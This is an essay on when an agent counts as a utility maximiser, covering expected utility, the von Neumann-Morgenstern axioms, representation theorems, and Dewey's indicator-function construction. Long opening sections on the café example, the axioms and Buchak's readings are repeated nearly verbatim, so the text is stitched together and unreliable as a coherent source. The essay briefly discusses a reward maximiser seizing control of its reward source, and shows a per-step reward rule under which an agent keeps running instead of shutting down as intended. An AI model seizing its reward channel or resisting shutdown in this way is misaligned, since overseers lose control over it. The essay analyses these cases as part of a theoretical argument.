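# When does an agent count as a utility maximiser?

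## What a utility function is, and two senses of "utility maximiser"

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose, a utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might get, with higher numbers for the things it prefers. A utility maximiser is an agent that picks whatever has the highest number. Economists model consumers this way, many philosophers use the idea to explain what rational choice is, and some writers on AI safety use it to predict how very capable machines would behave.

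The label is very easy to apply, though. If someone in a café picks tea over coffee, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, so that her choice maximises utility. If she had picked coffee, the observer could have swapped the numbers. Any order would have fit the description, so it is unclear what anyone learns about her from it.

That depends on what the numbers are assigned to. The drinker's options are the actions open to her at the moment of choice, here ordering tea or ordering coffee. An outcome is whatever her preferences are taken to be about. Here it is a cup of tea or a cup of coffee, but in other cases it might be a state of the world or a bundle of goods. Her history is the full sequence of her actions and observations up to a given time. For example, she came in, read the menu, saw the queue and asked for tea. Her policy is the rule that gives her action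 for every possible history, including histories that never happen. It might be to leave if the queue is long, and otherwise to order tea if the menu lists it and coffee if it doesn't.

A utility function gives a number to each member of a set, called its domain. The observer's function had a domain of two drinks. He could instead have numbered end states, such as the drinker sitting warm and slightly poorer, or whole histories. The choice of domain affects which behaviour the function can fit. Suppose she comes back the next day and orders coffee from the same menu. On the domain of two drinks, the function fits both orders only if it gives tea and coffee the same number. On the domain of whole histories, the observer can fit both orders without a tie by giving a 1 to "tea on Monday, then coffee on Tuesday" and a lower number to every other history.

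### Expected utility and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

So far the 1 and the 0 show only an order, so 7 and 3 would work just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility" compares such numbers to Mohs' scale of mineral hardness. Topaz is rated 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, but this doesn't mean that topaz is eight times as hard.

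The sizes of the numbers start to matter when the drinker is unsure what an option will bring. Say the café's coffee is always the same, while its tea is fresh 40% of the time and stewed the other 60%. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = P_A(o₁) × U(o₁) + P_A(o₂) × U(o₂) + …

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes option A. The table below shows the expected utilities under two utility functions, using figures from the encyclopedia's example about whether to carry an umbrella.

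| | Fresh tea | Coffee | Stewed tea | EU of ordering tea | EU of ordering coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 | 5 |
| U′ | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 | 4 |

Both functions rank fresh tea above coffee and coffee above stewed tea. But coffee has the higher expected utility under U, while tea does under U′. So if a drinker knows the odds and orders tea, her choice fits U′ but not U. Once her options include gambles, her choices can rule out some assignments of numbers.

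John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to run this in reverse, from preferences to numbers. Their starting point is an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They then assume four axioms, which in slightly modernised form are these:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
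- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves a preference as it was. If the drinker prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

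The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility.

Continuity lets us derive the numbers from the drinker's preferences. If fresh tea has utility 1 and stewed tea has utility 0, the utility of coffee is the probability p at which the drinker is indifferent between a certain coffee and a gamble that yields fresh tea with probability p and stewed tea otherwise. For a drinker who fits U, p is one half, because 5 lies halfway between 0 and 10. For one who fits U′, it is one third, because 4 lies a third of the way from 2 to 8. The café's 40% chance of fresh tea is below one half but above one third, so the first drinker orders coffee and the second orders tea.

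The 1 and the 0 at the ends were arbitrary, so the function is unique only up to its scale and zero point. You can get any other function that fits the same preferences by multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding a constant. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. "She likes fresh tea twice as much as coffee" therefore has no meaning in this framework. If you add 10 to every entry of U, 10 and 5 become 20 and 15, so the ratio changes but every choice stays the same.

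Not everyone accepts that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. For instance, an agent that assigned infinite value to an outcome would violate continuity, and one that could not compare certain goods would violate completeness. Defenders of the axioms use coherence arguments to try to show that such violations are mistakes by the agent's own standards. They argue that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will accept losses it could have avoided. But even if an agent satisfies every axiom, we cannot infer from this how it works internally.

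### From fitting a function to having one

The von Neumann-Morgenstern result is a representation theorem, meaning it shows that there are numbers that fit the agent's preferences. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent came by those preferences or assume that the agent computes anything.

Even if an observer can represent the drinker with a utility function, concluding that she has one takes a further premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility calls the Reality Condition. Several philosophers reject this premise because the same preferences also fit quite different representations. For example, suppose the drinker's degrees of belief are not 0.4 and 0.6 but their squares, 0.16 and 0.36, which are not probabilities because they do not add up to 1. If she weights each utility by the square root of her degree of belief, she will place exactly the same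 orders as before. Her orders therefore cannot show whether she is an expected utility maximiser with ordinary beliefs or has odd beliefs and follows a different rule.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that we cannot use representation theorems to establish what degrees of belief and utilities are, or to justify maximising expected utility. One could reply by stipulating that having a utility function just means having preferences that fit one. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it still has to explain why this representation is more useful than the alternatives.

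The term "utility maximiser" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, an agent is a utility maximiser if its choices maximise some utility function. In the mechanistic sense, an agent is a utility maximiser if it computes utilities for its options and bases its choices on those utilities. Someone who orders tea out of habit may be a utility maximiser only in the behavioural sense.

The instruction to maximise expected utility can be read in two similar ways. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak distinguishes a narrow reading, "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation", from a wide one, "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". The behavioural sense corresponds to the wide reading, since any function will do. The two readings can differ when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose a customer works out that tea has the higher utility but, distracted, orders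 coffee. If utilities are something she computes, she had a utility function and failed to maximise it. If they are only inferred from her orders, she counts as a maximiser if and only if some function fits all of them, including the mistaken one. Buchak suggests that an interpreter of human behaviour should look for the nearest consistent set of preferences and treat departures from it as lapses, so someone who runs at seven most mornings but occasionally oversleeps still prefers to run.

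Philosophers and economists have long argued over a closely related distinction, which Okasha (2015) discusses in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Philosophers typically hold a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, while economists typically hold a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing agents, but that theories of how agents ought to choose need the behaviouristic one.

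An agent can have preferences in the full mentalistic sense without being a utility maximiser in the mechanistic sense. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the reality of preferences and beliefs, but they also accept functionalism, the view that a state counts as a preference because of the role it plays in directing action. One of their examples is a cat that walks into the kitchen because it wants to eat and believes there is food there. On their account the want and the belief are real. The cat need not multiply utilities by probabilities to have them.

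The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer said in 2008 that, for economics, two theories with the same implications for choice are one theory, even if they describe the agent's inner workings differently. Dietrich and List answer that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also use Amartya Sen's case of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when there is a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is missing. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. The guest may be following a norm of politeness, seeking the host's esteem, or acting on preferences about apples and company together, and the choices alone do not reveal which.

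I find this persuasive, though limited. It also matters in practice because an observer sees only a few of an agent's choices, and explanations that fit those choices can lead to different predictions about the next one.

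## What a utility function is, and two senses of "utility maximiser"

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to the things an agent might get, with higher numbers for the things it prefers. A utility maximiser is an agent that picks whatever has the highest number. Economists model consumers this way, many philosophers use the idea to explain what rational choice is, and some writers on AI safety use it to predict how very capable machines would behave.

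The label "utility maximiser" is very easy to apply, though. If someone in a café picks tea over coffee, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, so that her choice maximises utility. If she had picked coffee, the observer could have swapped the numbers. The description would fit whatever she ordered, so it is unclear what we learn about her from it.

That depends on what the numbers are assigned to, and four terms help distinguish the possibilities. The drinker's options are the actions she can take at the moment of choice, here ordering tea or ordering coffee. An outcome is whatever we take her preferences to be about. Here it is a cup of tea or a cup of coffee, but in other cases it could be a state of the world or a bundle of goods. Her history is the full sequence of her actions and observations up to a given time. For example, she came in, read the menu, saw the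 queue and asked for tea. Her policy is the rule that gives her action for every possible history, including histories that never happen. For example, her policy might be to leave if the queue is long, and otherwise to order tea if the menu lists it and coffee if it doesn't.

A utility function assigns a number to each member of a set, called its domain. The observer's domain was the two drinks, but he could have used end states, such as the drinker sitting warm and slightly poorer, or whole histories. The choice of domain affects which behaviour the function can fit. If the drinker comes back the next day and orders coffee from the same menu, a function on the two drinks fits both orders only if it gives tea and coffee the same number. A function on whole histories can give a 1 to "tea on Monday, then coffee on Tuesday", so the observer can still describe her as a utility maximiser.

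### Expected utility and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

So far the 1 and the 0 represent only an order, so 7 and 3 would have done just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* compares such numbers to Mohs' scale of mineral hardness. Topaz has an 8 and talc a 1 because topaz scratches talc, but this doesn't mean that topaz is eight times as hard.

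The sizes of the numbers start to matter when the drinker is unsure what an option will bring. Say the café's coffee is always the same, while its tea is fresh 40% of the time and stewed the other 60%. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = P_A(o₁) × U(o₁) + P_A(o₂) × U(o₂) + …

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes option A. The table below shows the calculation for two utility functions. The figures come from the encyclopedia's example about whether to carry an umbrella.

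| | Fresh tea | Coffee | Stewed tea | EU of ordering tea | EU of ordering coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 | 5 |
| U′ | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 | 4 |

Both functions rank fresh tea above coffee and coffee above stewed tea. But coffee has the higher expected utility under U, while tea has the higher expected utility under U′. A drinker who knows the odds and orders tea therefore fits U′ but not U. Once her options include gambles, her choices rule out some assignments of numbers.

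John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to run this in reverse, from preferences to numbers. Their starting point is an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They then assume four axioms, which in slightly modernised form are these:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
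- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves a preference as it was. If the drinker prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

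The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's.

Continuity lets us derive utilities from preferences. If we set the utility of fresh tea to 1 and that of stewed tea to 0, the utility of coffee is the probability p at which the drinker is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble that yields fresh tea with probability p and stewed tea otherwise. For a drinker who fits U, p is one half, because 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. For one who fits U′, p is one third, because 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8. The café's 40% chance of fresh tea falls between these values, so the two drinkers order differently.

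The 1 and the 0 at the ends were arbitrary, so the function is unique only up to its scale and zero point. Any other function that fits the same preferences comes from multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding another constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), compares this to temperature, where multiplying Celsius by 9/5 and adding 32 gives Fahrenheit. "She likes fresh tea twice as much as coffee" therefore has no meaning in this framework. Adding 10 to every entry of U changes the 10 and 5 to 20 and 15 but leaves every choice the same.

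Not everyone accepts that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. An agent that assigned infinite value to an outcome would violate continuity, and an agent that could not compare some goods would violate completeness. Coherence arguments are meant to show that such violations are mistakes by the agent's own standards, on the grounds that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will accept losses it could have avoided. Even if an agent satisfies every axiom, we cannot infer from that how it reaches its choices internally.

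### From fitting a function to having one

The von Neumann-Morgenstern result is a representation theorem. It shows that there are numbers that fit the agent's preferences. The proof doesn't cover how the agent came to have those preferences, and no step in it involves the agent computing anything.

Inferring that she has a utility function from the fact that an observer can represent her with one requires a further premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility calls the Reality Condition. Several philosophers reject it, because the same preferences also fit quite different representations. For example, an observer could replace the drinker's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 with their squares, 0.16 and 0.36, and say that she weights each utility by the square root of her degree of belief. The new numbers are not probabilities, since they do not add up to 1,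 but she would place exactly the same orders. Her orders therefore cannot show whether she is an expected utility maximiser with ordinary beliefs or has odd beliefs and a different decision rule.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that representation theorems cannot be used to establish what degrees of belief and utilities are, or to justify maximising expected utility. One could reply by defining "having a utility function" as having preferences that fit one. This is consistent, but anyone who takes this position still has to explain why this representation is more useful than its rivals.

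The term "utility maximiser" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, an agent is a utility maximiser if its choices maximise some utility function. In the mechanistic sense, it is one if it computes utilities for its options and bases its choices on them. Someone who orders tea out of habit may be a utility maximiser only in the behavioural sense.

Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, draws a similar distinction between two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. The narrow reading is "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation", and the wide one is "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". The behavioural sense corresponds to the wide reading, since any function will do. Suppose someone calculates that tea has the higher utility but, distracted, orders coffee. If her utilities are something she computes, she failed to maximise her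 utility function. If we have only the pattern of her orders, then either some function fits the whole pattern, including the slip, or none does. Buchak suggests a less strict test for human beings, in which an interpreter looks for the nearest consistent set of preferences and treats the rest as lapses. On this test, someone who goes running at seven most mornings but occasionally oversleeps still prefers to run.

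*On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015) draws a closely related distinction between a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, and a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers have long tended to hold the mentalistic view, and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing agents, but that theories of how agents ought to choose need the behaviouristic one.

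Mentalism requires less than the mechanistic sense does. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the reality of preferences and beliefs, but they also accept functionalism, the view that a state counts as a preference because of the role it plays in directing action. One of their examples is a cat that walks into the kitchen because it wants to eat and believes there is food there. On their account, the want and the belief can be real without the cat multiplying utilities by probabilities. So an agent can have preferences in the full mentalistic sense without being a utility maximiser in the mechanistic sense.

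The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that, for economics, two theories of what happens inside an agent are the same theory if they imply the same choices. Dietrich and List answer that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also use Amartya Sen's case of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is missing. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a norm of politeness, seeking the host's esteem, or acting on preferences about apples and company together, and an observer cannot tell which from the choices alone. Which explanation is right also matters in practice, because an observer sees only a few of an agent's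 choices, and explanations that fit those choices can lead to different predictions about the next one.

The best-known prediction about advanced AI uses the behavioural sense. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out an argument that artificial general intelligences, systems that can perform cognitive tasks at a high level, will behave as if they maximise expected utility. This could be true of a machine with no utility function in its code.

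### Two complaints behind the word "empty"

People who call the description "utility maximiser" empty may mean that it rules out no behaviour, or that it gives no information about how the behaviour comes about. A description can be open to only one of these objections.

Whether the description rules anything out depends mostly on how finely the observer divides up outcomes. Buchak illustrates this with John Broome's character Maurice. Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, which bores him. And he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular, so no utility function on the three outcomes fits them. But they stop being circular if we count "home, when the alternative was Rome" and "home, when the alternative was mountaineering" as different outcomes.

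That seems right for Maurice, since he cares about cowardice. But the same move works for everybody. If each outcome includes the alternative the agent turned down, then no outcome appears in more than one choice the agent could face, so no choice can conflict with any other and every agent satisfies the theory. Buchak adds that the theory also becomes uninformative, because we can no longer infer anything from what an agent prefers in one situation about what they prefer in a slightly different one.

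Most philosophers therefore want some limit on when outcomes count as different. Broome would distinguish two outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other, which requires a standard of rationality from outside the agent. Philip Pettit would distinguish them only where they differ in some property the agent wants or wants to avoid. This test relies on the agent's own desires, but an observer must then know something about those desires before inferring them from the agent's choices.

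The complaint about mechanism remains even when the description makes testable predictions. Suppose the domain is fixed as tea, coffee and cocoa, and the drinker is described as ranking them in that order. If she orders cocoa tomorrow with tea on the menu, the description is wrong. But it could be right whether she deliberates, follows a habit or obeys her doctor. Dietrich and List call models of this kind paramorphic. They take the term from the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who calls a model paramorphic if it gets the behaviour right without matching the underlying process, and homeomorphic if it matches both.

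The opposite case is also possible. An engineer opens a drinks machine and finds a program that computes a number for each drink and dispenses the drink with the highest number. The machine is a utility maximiser in the mechanistic sense, and she knows how it chooses. But she doesn't know where the numbers come from, and until she learns something about them, she can't rule out any drink as the one it will dispense.

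## An arbitrary program wrapped in a utility function

Suppose the engineer who opened the drinks machine had found only rules, such as "if the second button is down, release a cocoa", instead of the number for each drink. She could have added numbers, giving a 1 to whichever drink the rules select and a 0 to the rest, and a line of code that releases the drink with the highest number. The machine would then be a utility maximiser, and it would release the same drinks as before. In 2011 the AI researcher Daniel Dewey gave a short proof that this works for any agent.

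### Dewey's construction

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, compares several designs for extremely intelligent machines. One is a reward maximiser, which tries to maximise a number it receives from outside, like the points in a video game. In an appendix to a draft of the paper, Dewey argued that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser would behave badly, because it could take control of whatever hands out the points. Another design, which he called an O-maximizer, uses a built-in utility function to score possible futures. He also wanted to find some behaviour typical of O-maximizers, but concluded that there is none, because one can write any agent in that form.

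To see why, take any agent A. At each step n it takes an action yₙ and then receives an observation xₙ. Write A(h) for the action that A takes after history h. Then fix a last step m and define a utility function on complete histories:

U_A(y₁x₁…yₘxₘ) = 1 if yₙ = A(y₁x₁…yₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁) for every step n, and 0 otherwise

An indicator utility function for an agent A assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.

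A second agent that maximises the expected value of U_A will behave exactly as A does. If it has matched A so far, it can guarantee that the finished history scores 1 by continuing to match A, whatever it observes. Any other action would put a mismatch in the history that no later action could remove, so the score would be 0. The second agent therefore takes A's action, and the same reasoning applies at every step.

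As an example, take a program that controls a lamp for two steps, with "on" and "off" as its two actions. It starts with the lamp off. A sensor then reports whether somebody has come into the room. If somebody has, the program switches the lamp on, and otherwise it leaves the lamp off. Leaving out whatever the sensor reports at the very end, there are eight possible histories, and two of them score 1:

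| First action | Sensor | Second action | U_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | somebody | on | 1 |
| off | somebody | off | 0 |
| off | nobody | off | 1 |
| off | nobody | on | 0 |
| on | either | either | 0 (four histories) |

Suppose the maximiser assigns probability p to somebody coming in. If it starts with "off" and then follows the program, its expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1. If it starts with "on", its expected utility is 0. It therefore starts with "off", and after the sensor reading it picks whichever second action completes a history with a score of 1. Neither expected utility depends on p, so the maximiser would do the same however likely it thought a visitor was.

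The program doesn't have to be sensible either. A lamp that lights up only in an empty room has its own indicator function, with the 1s in different rows. The lamp has two possible first actions and four possible rules for responding to the sensor, so it can behave in eight ways, and each of them maximises some function of this kind.

The maximiser copies A's behaviour but not necessarily its whole policy. For example, A might have a rule to switch the lamp off at once if it somehow starts on. The maximiser would be indifferent between the two actions in that case, because every history that begins with "on" scores 0. This makes no difference as long as the maximiser never makes a mistake.

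A also has to be deterministic. Suppose A tosses a fair coin to choose its first action. We could assign utility 1 to histories that begin with either action, but the maximiser would then be indifferent and could choose "on" every time. No utility function can make the coin toss better than every fixed choice, because the expected utility of a random choice is an average over the actions it might select, and an average is never higher than the best of them. A program with a pseudorandom number generator avoids this problem, because its seed determines what it does.

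Finally, if we want the maximiser to be a program that someone could run, A must be computable too.

The proof comes from Dewey's draft, and the published paper seems to leave it out. Dewey had to cut four pages for the August 2011 conference, and a reader who looked at both versions reported the omission. The draft is therefore probably the best source to cite for the proof, although the argument is short enough for anyone to check.

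### Rewarding an agent along the way

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use a similar construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to support their proposal for training AI systems. They would train one model to predict what a user would approve of, then use this model to reward an agent. They hope that a correct reward function would remove a class of problems, such as agents that resist being switched off or cause damaging side effects.

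To show that such a function exists, they let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. The agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. They conclude that an agent with an optimal policy would keep to H with probability 1. This conclusion requires a policy that can keep to H whatever the agent observes, a slightly stronger condition than H being non-empty.

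Leike and colleagues call the example trivial and note that it leaves several problems open. The reward model might lack the capacity to represent the function, need an unreasonable amount of data to learn it, or generalise badly. The trained agent might also not come close enough to the optimal policy.

Still, the generality of the construction helps them, because designers choose the reward function and want to know that at least one fits the behaviour they have in mind. But an observer trying to predict an unfamiliar agent learns nothing from the fact that some function fits. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has cited their version of the construction to make this point about observers.

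The exact rule for giving out rewards matters. One of the paper's co-authors has pointed out that a natural rule can go wrong, namely rewarding the agent at each step for doing what A would do given the history so far, whether or not it has made mistakes earlier. Suppose that A shuts down at step 1, which ends the run. If it is somehow still running, A's policy is to wait at steps 2 and 3 and shut down at step 4. The table compares A with an agent that waits at step 1 and follows A's policy from then on.

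| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total if each action counts separately | Total if the whole history must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shut down | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Agent that deviates once | wait | wait | wait | shut down | 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 |

If each action is rewarded separately, the maximiser keeps running to collect more rewards, which A would never do. To prevent this, the reward has to stay at 0 after any deviation. The rule in Leike and colleagues ensures this when H contains only the histories that match A throughout, since no later action can remove an earlier mismatch. Dewey's function avoids the problem by giving a single score to the complete history.

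Shah replied that he had assumed an endless run, for which either rule works. This is correct if the agent discounts later rewards by a constant factor per step. A then receives the maximum reward at every step, so a deviation can only reduce the total. But Leike and colleagues also mention agents that maximise their average reward. When each action counts separately, a single mistake doesn't affect the average over an endless run, so an agent that deviates once and then conforms forever does as well as A. If the whole history must match, that agent's average falls to 0.

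### Do the numbers do any work?

Tyler (2011) recommended the draft of Dewey's paper that April in a newsgroup post named after it, *Learning What to Value*. He later defended the construction in online arguments with Richard Kennaway, who calls the indicator function the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the sharpshooter who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

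The argument for this construction starts with a program that models an agent. At each moment, a wrapper lists the available actions and runs the model to find out which one the agent would take. It assigns that action a utility of 1 and the others 0, then outputs the action with the highest utility. The wrapped program assigns utilities to its options and takes the best one, which is what people usually mean by a utility maximiser. If human behaviour is computable, the same construction works for humans, so it is wrong to say that no utility function could describe them.

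Critics object that the program chooses an action before it assigns any utilities. The wrapped lamp program reads the sensor, arrives at "on", labels "on" with a 1, and then selects the action labelled 1. Without the last two steps, the lamp would behave the same way. Defenders answer that those steps are essential, because without them the program wouldn't be a utility maximiser and the proof would fail. This is true, but it shows only that the proof needs the steps, which are unnecessary for running the lamp or predicting what it will do.

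The two sides also disagree about whether we still need the original agent, A, once we have the maximiser. Defenders say we don't. Critics say that A is still there, because the maximiser has to run a copy of it to find out which option has utility 1. Defenders reply that the maximiser's internals don't matter as long as it picks the option with the highest utility.

The maximiser need not contain A. The table for the lamp has eight histories, so a machine could simply store their scores and look them up. This quickly becomes impossible for longer runs. With two actions and two observations per step, a run of 50 steps has 4⁵⁰ histories, or about 10³⁰. Even for two steps, though, somebody had to work out what A would do in order to fill in the table. The critics are therefore right that all the information in the scores comes from A, but wrong that A must remain inside the maximiser.

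Another objection is that the wrapped program is not a utility-based model of anything. On this view, the parts of a model should correspond to parts of the thing it models and interact in the same way. The lamp program has one part that reads the sensor and another that operates the switch, but none that corresponds to the utilities 1 and 0. The defence is that wrapping starts with a working model, and a model with something added to it is still a model.

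Both claims seem correct. The wrapped program is still a model of the lamp, but not because of the utilities. In Wakker's terms it is paramorphic, since the numbers match nothing in the lamp's own process. Economists use paramorphic models all the time, so this alone isn't a serious fault. But a good paramorphic model lets us predict choices we haven't yet seen.

### Prediction, and useful tautologies

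Critics say that an indicator function predicts nothing, because we have to know what the agent does before we can say which history to assign a 1. Defenders reply that wrapping isn't circular if we start with a model that predicts the agent, because the wrapped version predicts the agent equally well.

The two sides are describing different situations. If we have the lamp's code, we can wrap it in a utility function and get correct predictions, but we could get the same predictions from the code alone. Now suppose we don't have the code and have watched the lamp only once. The lamp was off, somebody came in, and it went on. Two of the eight indicator functions fit this observation. One gives a 1 to staying off in an empty room, and the other gives a 1 to going on. So we can't predict what the lamp will do when nobody comes in from the claim that it maximises an indicator function.

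A defender could say that we should prefer the simpler of the utility functions that fit. People's behaviour mostly makes sense in terms of a few purposes, so the simplest functions that fit it probably won't look like lists of whatever they happened to do. This reply is promising, and we will test it on the case of the thermostat and the maze-solver. But Dewey's proof treats every function alike, so the preference for simple ones has to be added to the construction.

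Defenders also claim that the wrapped version is hardly any longer than the original. The wrapping adds the same few lines of code however long the original program is, so the shortest utility-based model of an agent is never much longer than its shortest model of any kind. One critic compared this to advertising a new file format on the grounds that it stores the same information in only a few more bytes. The claim about length is right, and it refutes the view that a utility-based model of a person must be vastly more complicated than other models, but it gives us no reason to prefer the utility-based one.

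Another defence is that the description is useful even though it is a tautology. Pythagoras' theorem is also a tautology, in the sense that it follows from the axioms of geometry, and people find it very useful. Separating an agent into beliefs and a utility function shows us which part stays fixed, which part changes with its surroundings, and what sort of future the agent will try to bring about.

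That account explains well why utility functions are often useful. Take the drinker from the café whose choices fit U. If the café improves and she learns that the chance of fresh tea has risen from 40% to 60%, the expected utility of tea rises from 4 to 6. Coffee stays at 5, so she will switch to tea. We can predict this without having seen her face those odds before, by keeping her utilities fixed and changing her beliefs. Pythagoras' theorem is useful in much the same way, since it lets us work out the third side of a right-angled triangle from the other two.

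The indicator function doesn't allow anything like this. The maximiser's beliefs about who might enter the room made no difference to what it did, because p dropped out of the calculation. All of the lamp program's responses to its surroundings went into the utility function, which was supposed to be the fixed part. If we know the lamp's utilities only for histories in which somebody comes in, we cannot work out its utilities for other histories. Tautologies can be useful, but this one doesn't let us infer anything new from what we already know.

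Some ordinary preferences depend on the past. Someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may want jam in the next one, and to represent this, her utility function has to include what she ate before. Letting utility depend on history also lets us fit a utility function to a program whose choices go round in a circle, as Maurice's preferences did, by making the numbers depend on which pair was on offer. A critic could rightly object that this merely copies the program into the utility function. But we can't deal with indicator functions just by excluding the past from the domain, because that would also exclude preferences like the one for jam.

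### The objection from lotteries

Critics have also argued that an indicator function isn't a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, which must assign values to lotteries as well as to outcomes. They say these values must fill an interval, whereas an indicator function takes only the values 0 and 1. Giving each lottery the average value of its possible results could supply the values in between, but any real-world lottery that the agent takes or refuses is already part of a history that scores 0 or 1.

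This fails as a formal objection. The 0 and the 1 are utilities of histories, so the expected utility of a lottery over histories is its probability of producing a history that scores 1, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Ranking lotteries by this probability satisfies all four axioms, as any ranking by expected utility does. The theorem doesn't require the outcomes to have more than two different utilities.

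Real gambles don't break the axioms either, but they do show what has gone wrong. Imagine a program that orders drinks and makes these choices:

- Between fresh tea and stewed tea, it takes fresh tea.
- Between coffee and a gamble with a 40% chance of fresh tea and a 60% chance of stewed tea, it takes the gamble.
- Between coffee and a gamble with a 60% chance of fresh tea and a 40% chance of stewed tea, it takes the coffee.

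If we set fresh tea at 1 and stewed tea at 0, the second choice means that coffee is worth at most 0.4, and the third means that it is worth at least 0.6. So the only utility function on the three drinks that fits is one that values them all equally, which would give the program no reason to take fresh tea over stewed.

This difficulty doesn't arise if we assign utilities to histories. We give a utility of 1 to "took the 40% gamble and got fresh tea", "took the 40% gamble and got stewed tea", "turned down the 60% gamble and got coffee", and so on. The 40% gamble then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.

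When outcomes are whole histories, a cup of fresh tea won at 40% odds and a cup of fresh tea won at 60% odds are different outcomes. The von Neumann-Morgenstern method of measuring utilities only works if the same coffee and the same two teas come up again at different odds. Here no outcome appears in two different choices, so we can't use the method on this program. We can still say that it would prefer, for example, a 70% chance of a history that scores 1 to a 60% chance, but we have made that preference up. The program never faces such a choice, because every history that scores 0 includes something it wouldn't do.

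The critics are therefore right to complain, as Buchak did about Maurice, that the axioms rule nothing out when outcomes are divided this finely, but the indicator function doesn't break an axiom.

### Utilities before choices

Requiring a utility maximiser in the mechanistic sense to compute its utilities before it chooses would exclude only the version of the recipe I described above. The wrapped lamp program chooses first and assigns utilities afterwards, but that order is easy to change.

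Here is a version that scores its options first. Somebody has come in, and the machine has to set the lamp.

1. It scores "off". To do this it runs the original program on the history so far, gets "on", compares this with "off", and returns 0.
2. It scores "on". It runs the original program again, gets "on", finds that the two match, and returns 1.
3. It compares the scores and switches the lamp on.

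This machine computes a utility for every option before it acts, and its output depends on those utilities. If a fault swapped the two scores between steps 2 and 3, the lamp would stay off. We can no longer delete the labels without affecting the lamp, unless we rebuild the rest of the machine. So the machine satisfies the previous section's definition of a mechanistic utility maximiser as written.

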